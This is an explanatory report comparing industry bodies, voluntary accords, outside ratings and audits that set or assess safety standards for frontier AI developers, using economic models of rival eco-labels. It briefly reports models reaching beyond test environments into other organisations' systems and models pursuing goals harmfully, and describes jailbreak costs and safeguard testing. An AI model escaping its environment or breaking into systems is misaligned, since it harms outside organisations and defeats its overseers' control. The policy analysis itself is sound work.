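The critic's other argument is that an easy label can tighten its requirements once firms have joined. Darnall and her co-authors also mention the possibility that industry labels get poor performers started and prepare them for stricter labels. But by their own figures, only 44% of industry labels require firms to improve over time, compared with 62% of independent ones. The coffee label 4C was designed as a first step, but sponsors seldom publish the evidence needed to test this, which is the number of farms that went on to a stricter label.

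The two are closer on remedies than their exchange suggests. The reply recommends that NGOs, companies, governments and academics write standards together, and says that the best standard is one that thrills nobody. MediaPost's *EcoLabels* quotes a column in which Lyon calls for "a few labels" with clear standards that NGOs and industry have agreed on. The mining industry's consolidated standard would fit the call for fewer labels. Whether it would also count as agreed between NGOs and industry depends on how much say the NGOs have, and the 25 organisations that signed the 2024 letter evidently thought NGOs had too little.

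## Who sets standards for frontier AI developers, and who rates them?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their customers face much the same problem as timber buyers. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records can judge the summaries, but it can't judge how well the developer protects the model from theft or how carefully it tested for dangerous abilities.

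Developers can already be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had passed an outside audit against it. Any organisation that makes or uses AI can apply, and passes by having suitable policies and processes. The standard does not limit what a model may be able to do. For the risks particular to frontier models, there is so far only guidance from an industry body, a plan for a stronger industry body, a set of voluntary promises and several outside ratings.

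### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is a member-funded non-profit, which makes it the closest equivalent in AI to the trade association in Fischer and Lyon's models. It also has a grant programme for outside researchers, the AI Safety Fund, which the founding companies and several philanthropists started with more than $10 million.

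The Frontier Model Forum mostly publishes guidance. According to its *Publications*, it had issued 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports by the end of July 2026, on subjects such as measuring the computing power used in training and keeping AI agents secure. Eight of the briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles. In March 2025 the Forum also announced an agreement to share information about threats to models and weaknesses in them. In November 2026 it added a scale that ranks the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, but the scale does not rank companies.

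The Frontier Model Forum's list includes no certificates or grades for developers, and the Forum has not yet set a standard that a company could pass or fail. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what its members do or are considering, "rather than prescribed standards", and adds that no such standards existed at the time.

Outside assessors can do three kinds of work for a developer, according to the Forum:

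- **Confirming the developer's own tests.** Assessors may run the tests again, check that they measure the right thing, or examine the reasoning that leads from the results to a claim that the model is safe. A test of general microbiology, for instance, may reveal little about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.
- **Testing with different methods.** Assessors choose their own tests, which may include trying to break through the model's safeguards.
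- **Adding expertise or staff.** Assessors do work that the developer can't easily do itself, such as tests that involve classified knowledge. In this role they are closer to contractors than to auditors.

Repeating a test is most useful when a model scores close to a limit. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least half of a large set of hacking tasks, and its new model can complete 52% of them. If the company tests the model on 100 tasks chosen at random, there is about a 31% chance that it will score below 50% and the safeguards won't apply. If an outside assessor then tests it on another 100 random tasks, the chance that it will score below 50% on both tests is about 10%. Rerunning the original 100 tasks would help less, because if those tasks were unrepresentative, they still would be.

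To repeat a test, an assessor needs nearly the same version of the model and the exact prompts, which the company may want to keep secret. Few organisations can do such work well, and assessors use different methods, so their results are hard to compare.

The Forum lets developers decide when to bring in outside assessors and how much to show them. It says outside assessments complement a company's internal safety work but don't replace it. Unlike an auditor for the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), an assessor who follows the Forum's guidance has no published standard to apply, no yearly schedule and no other company checking the work.

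### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. He expected most of the money to come from industry, since the organisation would need top technical staff and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

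Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By early December, there was no sign that it had launched.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would act as a label's sponsor does, but unlike the FSC, it would also approve its own auditors.

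The companies have not said what the authority could do to a developer that broke its rules, or whether it would test models itself, as Hassabis proposed. They also have not said whether a developer that met its standards would receive anything to show customers. The only certificates in the reported plan are for auditors.

The companies took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States. FINRA is a private organisation that its member firms pay for, but the law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong, so a broker that FINRA expels generally can't stay in that business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules.

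An AI developer could leave an authority that has no legal backing and keep selling its models. Suppose the authority told a member to delay a new model by two months, at a cost of $500 million in lost sales. The member would have a financial reason to obey only if leaving would cost it more, perhaps because large customers or insurers insisted on membership. The three companies originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The current plan therefore copies FINRA's structure without the legal backing that gives FINRA most of its power.

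Some competitors object to the largest companies writing the rules for AI. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accepts that AI needs rules but accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Europe's small forest owners had a similar complaint about the environmental groups in the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC).

### The White House accord

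On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made promises to the US government in a two-page document signed with President Trump. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, uses its other title, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

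*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. The accord originally had no dates. In early December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The table matches the dates to the layers.

| Layer | What each company agreed to have | Deadline |
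|---|---|---|
| Controls | Ways to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them from hacking other systems | Timetable by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | An independent outsider who assesses whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
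| Board committee | Independent directors who receive reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The rule about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. In Anthropic's four cases, the models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

On these dates, a company can hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. Each company also writes its own internal standards. One might require staff to stop training whenever a model tries to reach an outside system, while another might only require them to record the attempt. Both companies' auditors could truthfully report that the controls work. The accord therefore gives customers some reason to believe that a company follows its own standards, but no reason to believe that those standards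 are strict.

Customers may not learn even that, because the auditors report to a committee of the company's board. The auditors also have no deadline.

The commitments are voluntary, and the government has announced no way to enforce them. Trump called them "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The measures could still become law under the accord, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described as a start.

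Even without enforcement, the accord has given six companies a public date by which to hire an auditor, whereas the Forum's guidance encouraged outside assessments "where appropriate". Journalists can easily check on 1 January whether the companies have hired one.

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. If the planned authority goes ahead, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI will be discussing standards in the authority, in the Forum and under the accord.

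On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or shared limits on risk, The Next Web reported that month. The Dumfries House Principles, also voluntary, followed in December.

Governments are also working on the technical content of future standards. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wants to work with their developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards. It does not intend to impose requirements, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

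### The AI Safety Index

The best-known outside rating comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. The institute resembles the NGOs that campaigned in the forestry dispute, but it rates developers instead of offering them a label.

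The latest edition of the AI Safety Index appeared in July 2026. Seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas, according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas. The companies did very badly on existential safety, which concerns their plans for preventing a catastrophe if they build AI that people can't control.

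The leading companies have never received high grades. In the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba a D or D-minus. No company scored above a D on existential safety.

For the 2025 editions, the institute's staff collected evidence from companies' published documents, outside research and a questionnaire sent to each company. The experts graded every company in each area, whether or not it had answered the questionnaire, and the institute averaged the grades.

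Averaging allows strong areas to make up for weak ones. On the usual American scale, where a B is worth 3 points and an F is worth none, a company with a B in five areas and an F in existential safety would average 2.5, between a C+ and a B-. If the index set a minimum for every area, as the mining label IRMA does at its middle levels, no developer in the December 2025 edition could have reached a level that required at least a C in every area.

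The index also depends heavily on what companies disclose. If one developer has excellent security but publishes nothing about it, and another has mediocre security but describes it at length, the experts may well give the second a better grade. This gives companies a reason to publish more, which is useful. But unlike FSC auditors, who can inspect a forest in person, the experts who grade AI companies can't inspect a developer's computers or read its internal test results unless the company shares them.

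The index has no pass mark, though news reports can make it sound as if it does. One example is La Nación's *Empresas de IA no cumplen con estándares de seguridad, advierte informe* ("AI companies do not meet safety standards, report warns", 2026). The experts gave their opinion of how well the nine companies were doing, but there was no agreed standard for the companies to meet.

The experts can also criticise conduct that a standard might not cover. In the latest edition they faulted Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a missile strike that killed about 120 people at a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know how the military had used the system. He said that even such a use would not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.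 A forest auditor has much less freedom, because a company that meets every published requirement is entitled to its certificate.

The institute depends mainly on donations, the largest from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. It therefore has no fees to lose by giving a developer a bad grade. But it has strong views about AI, and some developers may suspect that no company could satisfy it. One of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, was also an early investor in Anthropic, which ranks first. The institute reduces both problems by using outside experts as graders, although it chooses the experts and the questions.

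### Ratings of models

Other organisations test the models themselves, which takes less cooperation from the developer because anyone can pay to use a released model.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, launched a ranking of models' safeguards in July 2026. Its researchers estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

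A price is easier to interpret than a letter grade. A customer may disagree with an expert about whether a company's governance deserves a B, but most criminals can clearly afford $300. The two ratings can also differ for the same company without either being wrong. Google came third of eight in the institute's December 2025 index, which covers far more than safeguards against misuse.

Together with the ranking, FAR.AI published a proposed minimum standard for safeguards, which is the nearest thing to an NGO-sponsored standard for frontier developers. At least one developer already uses each defence in it, so it is hard for a company to argue that a requirement is impractical. This also means that no single requirement can go beyond what the most careful developer already does, although a company might still have a lot of work to do to meet all of them.

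Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its own safety index on 1 December. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Both matter, because a model that refused everything would never help a criminal but would be useless to everyone else. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when users try common tricks.

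Artificial Analysis introduced the index citing recent incidents in which models caused harm while persistently pursuing their goals. Refusal tests don't measure this behavior, because a model could refuse every dangerous request and still break into another company's computers while carrying out an innocent one. Artificial Analysis describes the index as a first step.

Neither of these ratings shows how a developer behaves before it releases a model. If a company trained a dangerous model and used it only internally, or stored its models where thieves could easily copy them, outside testers would have no way to detect it.

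### A proposal for deeper audits

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and a large group of co-authors proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors get secure access to information that developers don't publish. The auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and compare its systems and practices with whatever standards apply.

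Because audits vary in thoroughness, the proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels". The first is an audit over a limited period with limited access. The fourth is continuous checking, thorough enough to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. Brundage and his co-authors recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

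A higher level means that the auditor can be more certain, not that the company is safer. An auditor could be certain that a developer's safeguards are poor. If companies advertised their levels, customers could easily mistake a thorough audit for a strict standard, as timber buyers might with an audited industry label.

The White House accord does not require any particular depth of audit. Until somebody defines a minimum, a company could meet the 31 December deadline and count as "externally audited" by hiring a firm to read its policies and interview a few managers, or by giving a specialist team months of access to its models and staff.

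### Who controls what

The table compares these bodies and programmes as they stood in early December 2026.

| Body or programme | Who controls it | Who pays | Do developers opt in? | What it can see | What a developer could display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Yes | What members share | Membership, but no certificate or grade |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting it up | Probably industry | Probably | Undecided | Undecided; the reported certificates are for auditors |
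| Audits under the White House accord | Each company chooses its own auditor | Each company | Yes | What the company shows the auditor | No mark, though a company could publish its audit |
| AI Security Institute | British government | British taxpayers | Yes, for access before release | Released models, and others that developers share | No mark |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, with outside experts as graders | Mainly donors | No | Public evidence and answers to a questionnaire | A letter grade |
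| AI Security Leaderboard | FAR.AI | Mainly grants and donations | No | Behaviour of the models it tests | A rank |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis, a private company | No | Behaviour of the models it tests | A score |
| Audits proposed by Brundage and co-authors | Independent auditors | Not settled | Yes, unless a law required them | Confidential information, with more access at higher levels | An assurance level, which describes the audit and not the company's safety |

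## What do the models predict for AI, and where do they fail to fit?

Economists built the models of rival labels for products such as timber and coffee. The predictions below for AI developers are inferred from those models, not from any study of AI. Most are hard to test so far because developers can't yet choose between an industry certificate and a stricter independent one.

### An industry standard that members can meet cheaply

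In Fischer and Lyon's 2014 model, a trade association sets whatever standard earns its industry the most profit. An AI industry body with the same aim would mostly ask for what its members already do or could do at little cost.

The evidence so far fits. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance describes its members' own practices, and under the White House accord each company writes its own internal standards. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also work out how laboratories should carry out their existing safety promises, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* ("Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push to set up an AI safety organisation"), which relays reporting by The Information.

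But the authority's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are three of the leading developers, not the whole industry. In the 2014 model, the firms that can improve most cheaply prefer a strict standard. If the founders can make their models safe more cheaply than smaller companies can, the authority might set a standard that is cheap for them to meet and demanding for everyone else. The prediction is therefore about how much the standard costs members, not how strict it looks. It would be wrong if the standard made a founder delay an important release or pay for expensive safeguards that it had not already planned.

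### Stricter demands from independent bodies

The same model predicts that an NGO will demand more of firms than an industry association will, if firms' costs follow one of the common distributions. Independent bodies seem hard to satisfy. The AI Safety Index has given every company very low grades on existential safety, and FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard for safeguards.

This is weaker support than it looks. An NGO in the model limits how strict its standard is because firms drop its label if the standard is too strict. A rater loses no members however harshly it grades, so we can't infer from its low grades what standard it would set if it needed developers to join.

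AI could also be an exception to the model's prediction that the NGO's standard will be stricter. The prediction can fail when a few firms have low costs and most have high ones, which may well be true of frontier AI. An NGO might then prefer a modest standard that every developer would accept, while an association run by the leading developers chose a stricter one. A fair test would need two standards on the same subject, such as protecting models from theft. The prediction would be wrong if the NGO's standard were no stricter than the industry's.

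### Which certificate would developers choose?

In the models, each firm chooses whichever label earns it more. In the 2014 worked example, five times as many firms choose the industry's label as the NGO's. If AI developers had the same choice, most would presumably choose the industry's certificate.

The closest evidence is that companies readily sign broad promises, as they did with the Dumfries House Principles in December 2026. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories to the ten principles, which took about two months to negotiate. But a non-profit, the Ditchley Foundation, drafted them, and nobody had to turn down a stricter commitment to sign. The principles show that undemanding commitments spread quickly, whoever sponsors them.

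The prediction would fail if most leading developers chose a strict independent certificate when an easier industry one was available. They might also get both certificates, as many forest owners do. Holding both would contradict the models, but it would be good for safety because the strict rules would still apply.

### When would an industry certificate do harm?

The effect of a weaker certificate depends on how many developers would otherwise have met the stricter one. With only a few developers, a single company can change the effect. In the invented example below, a strict independent certificate requires 10 units of improvement, while a weaker industry certificate requires 4 and attracts all nine developers.

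| Developers that would have met the strict certificate | Total improvement with the strict certificate only | Total improvement if all nine take the industry's | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 36 | +16 |
| 3 | 30 | 36 | +6 |
| 4 | 40 | 36 | −4 |
| 5 | 50 | 36 | −14 |

No developer currently holds a strict independent certificate, so the authority cannot draw any developers away from one. If the authority launches first and an NGO follows, the order will be the same as in mining. In the 2014 model, an NGO that enters second can only increase total improvement.

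The loss could instead come from regulation that never passes. Fischer and Lyon cite a 2004 paper by Heyes and Maxwell, who found that a voluntary NGO label can leave society worse off by weakening political support for a better compulsory standard. Having both the label and the compulsory standard was better than having either alone. An industry body could plausibly have the same effect as the NGO label, since companies can point to it when they argue against a law.

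So far the order of events does not support this worry. A draft executive order on AI oversight stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules, according to 李. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. The failure to regulate led to the plan for a purely private authority, although the authority could still make later laws less likely.

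Outsiders could check for harm by comparing each developer's published safety policy before and after the authority sets its standard. It would be a loss if a company weakened its own policy to match the standard, and a gain if a company with no serious policy adopted it.

### What if both sides offered levels?

Fischer and Lyon's 2019 model, in which both sponsors offer tiered labels, predicts that the top tier will be set at the level most profitable for the lowest-cost firms. If the same held for AI, leading developers would turn down an independent body's top tier if the industry's top tier were more profitable for them, and the independent body would have to lower its top tier or lose those developers.

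Developers have no competing tiers to choose from yet. The four "AI Assurance Levels" that Brundage and his co-authors proposed describe how thorough an audit is, so they can't be used to test the prediction. The prediction would fail if the leading developers chose an independent top tier that cost them noticeably more than the industry's. That could happen if customers trusted the independent body more, because in this model even a small trust advantage supports a much stricter top tier.

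### A rating has no members to lose

Developers never joined the AI Safety Index, so they can't leave it for an easier certificate. This removes the main way in which an industry label weakens an NGO's label in the models. A rating can still lose three things:

- **Attention.** A developer with the authority's certificate could display it and ignore a C+ from the Future of Life Institute. Customers who know little about either might give them equal weight.
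- **Information.** If companies stopped answering the institute's questionnaire and gave their evidence to the authority in confidence, the graders would have less to go on. The authority could also help them, if the incident reports it plans to standardise were public.
- **Access.** Anyone can pay to test a released model, but a developer could close the accounts of researchers who try to break its safeguards.

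If fewer companies answer the questionnaire after the authority launches, that would be an early sign of trouble. However, a rater can grade the certificate itself, which a competing label can't do credibly. Lead the Charge did this for mining schemes, and a similar assessment could show customers how strict the authority's standard was.

### Few developers, and attackers who can choose

The firms in Fischer and Lyon's models are too small to influence a label. A forest label is barely affected if one sawmill leaves, but the authority might not survive if Google left. Each founder can therefore bargain over the rules in a way those firms cannot. Li's model accounts for market power by having two large firms, but only one of them ever improves. That is too pessimistic for AI, where several developers already have safeguards.

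The models also add up the improvements that firms make, which makes less sense for AI misuse than for forests. Protecting one more hectare of forest does about the same good whoever owns it, but criminals can choose the AI system that is easiest to exploit.

Suppose that breaking the safeguards of three AI systems costs an attacker $1 million each, while breaking those of six others costs $300 each. The attacker will choose one of the six and pay $300. If all nine developers switched to a weaker standard that made every system cost $20,000 to break, the attacker would pay almost 70 times as much. The models of label competition would not capture this increase because they add up results across developers, and the combined cost of breaking all nine systems would fall by 94%.

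For this kind of risk, a modest standard that covers every developer is better than a strict one that covers a few. But coverage has to be nearly complete, and 李 reports that the authority does not expect to assess Meta or many open-source developers in its first round. Its standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough.

The risk that people lose control of an extremely capable AI system would come mainly from the few developers furthest ahead. For that risk, the strictness of the rules for those developers may matter more than how many others join.

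### Most of the people at risk are not customers

A bank has good reason to pay for an AI model that is reliable and keeps the bank's data private. But if the model helped a stranger make a biological weapon, the bank would suffer only a tiny share of the harm. Forest protection also benefits many people who never buy the wood, but some shoppers pay extra because they care about forests. Business customers may be less willing to pay for the safety of strangers.

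To show how much this matters, the table reworks the 2014 model's main example with smaller price premiums. In that example, each sponsor in turn has the only label. All figures are calculated from Fischer and Lyon's formulas.

| What buyers pay for improvement | NGO's standard | Association's standard | Total improvement, NGO | Total improvement, association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 9 | 2.16 | 1.40 | 0.94 |
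| Half as much | 4 | 1.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| A fifth as much | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Total improvement falls much faster than the premium, because fewer firms certify and each certified firm improves less. At the smallest premium, neither label achieves much and the choice of sponsor hardly matters. If AI customers pay little for safety, finding someone who will demand a certificate may matter more than deciding who should issue it.

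The premium in the model could stand for any reward, not just a higher price. Developers also want to avoid lawsuits, new laws and bad publicity, and to keep employees who worry about safety.

### Who might demand a certificate?

In forestry, demand for certified wood came from a few large retailers rather than from shoppers. Insurers could create similar demand for AI certification by charging less for cover when a model's developer holds a certificate.

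Many insurers are instead avoiding the risk. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that clauses excluding AI are spreading through American general and professional liability policies. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market that is split on coverage and has no clear standard. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to help an AI insurance market develop in the United States.

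Insurers that exclude all AI from coverage give developers no reason to seek a certificate. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for insurance if it uses an uncertified model and $150,000 if it uses a certified one. It would then pay up to $50,000 a year more for the certified model. If its policy excludes all AI, the certificate saves it nothing on insurance.

Some insurers want to cover AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in July 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with its own standard and audits. This is close to what retailers did for timber, although the standard concerns particular AI products more than how a frontier developer behaves before release.

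Insurers will also tend to undervalue preventing catastrophes. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that such a disaster could exceed what insurers can cover. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1% would be worth $50 million a year to society. But an insurer whose policy pays out at most $500 million would save only $500,000 a year, so it would offer no larger discount than that.

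The filing also discloses to investors indemnities with no upper limit, which are promises to cover other parties' losses. A customer with such a promise needs a certificate less, at least for losses the developer could afford to pay. Investors have a reason to care about safety, since they would lose money if an accident ruined the company. They would be acting on ratings if, for instance, a large fund refused to buy shares in any developer rated below a C.

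Governments can reward safety through the law as well as through what they buy. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, drafted by independent experts. Signing it gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Most of the leading American developers accepted a detailed standard that industry had not written, apparently because it made a legal duty easier to meet. This suggests that a government can create demand for a safety standard when customers don't, even if the standard is voluntary.

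### The case for an industry body, and the fears about it

An industry body for AI has some advantages, because the developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models best and have the computing power that large-scale tests require. Some members of the authority's working group doubt that the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has the resources to keep up with frontier models. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs the independent evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's centre, although the working group had not approached everyone on its list.

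Developers may also give a body they control access to things they would never show a campaign group, such as unreleased models and details of security failures. An outside rater can't reconstruct these from public documents.

Speed is another advantage. The companies hoped to launch the authority within a year of Hassabis's proposal, whereas the mining label IRMA took 14 years to publish its first audit. An imperfect standard introduced quickly could prevent more harm than a better one that arrived several generations of models later. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) makes a related case for the White House accord, which he considers in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation.

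One fear is that the rules will be weak. In September 2026, Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation that may not solve the problem.

Others fear that the rules will keep competitors out. Cohere's Aidan Gomez wrote that the dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect, according to The Straits Times. If the authority required members to monitor how customers use their models, open-weight developers could not comply, because anyone can download their models and run them on computers the developers can't see. That might be a sensible safety rule, since nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have copied it, but it would also remove some of the founders'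 cheapest competitors.

A standard can demand little improvement and still exclude small developers. Suppose certification requires $10 million of paperwork and audits but hardly any change in how a company trains its AI. That is 0.1% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but a fifth of the budget of one that spends $50 million. Fischer and Lyon's models can't represent this case because a firm's costs in them depend on how much it improves, so a standard that demands little is always cheap to meet. Lower fees for small developers would help, as group certification did for small forest owners.

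### What competitors may agree to

American antitrust law limits what competing companies can agree to, even for the sake of safety. On 18 September 2026, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), four named plaintiffs are suing on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of the companies' paying chatbot users, and argue that slower progress would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

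The plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September. Dario Amodei published an essay that day calling for the industry to cooperate on a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favourably in public. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to a private agreement between competitors. They still have to prove that such an agreement existed, and public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one.

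Amodei's essay had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for one. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators tried to create an antitrust exemption by law, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption.

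Antitrust experts mostly advised against an exemption too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel whether the law should treat a joint slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. The most common answer was that companies need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. Several experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it is likely to challenge a proposed plan. One thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Another warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. The Chamber quotes the experts anonymously and gives no count, so their answers are more useful for their reasons than as a poll.

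One expert pointed to a 1978 Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court rejected that defence. If AI companies agreed to delay their models, a court might likewise refuse to weigh the safety benefits against the loss of competition.

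Federal agencies are revising their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked them to define safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, and the Mercatus Center wants more certainty for joint standards and safety testing. Such guidance would reassure companies about enforcement by the agencies, but it would not stop private lawsuits like the subscribers'.

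People disagree about how much useful work antitrust law prevents. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that antitrust risk may deter laboratories from joint testing and sharing information. The International Center for Law & Economics gives the example of a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only the public ones. Antitrust worries may have been one reason for that limit, but companies also want to keep unreleased products secret from competitors. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

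The competition authority's view will depend largely on the kind of rule the industry body makes. A shared method for testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks restricts competition very little, while a rule that no member may release a model until all members have passed the test restricts it a lot. The rules that burden members most are therefore often the ones with the greatest legal risk, which gives an industry body another reason to keep its standard easy to meet.

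An independent sponsor probably has more freedom here. If an NGO published a strict standard that included delays, and each developer decided separately whether to adopt it, they would not need to agree on anything with one another. In their lawsuit, the subscribers accept that a company may decide on its own to slow down.
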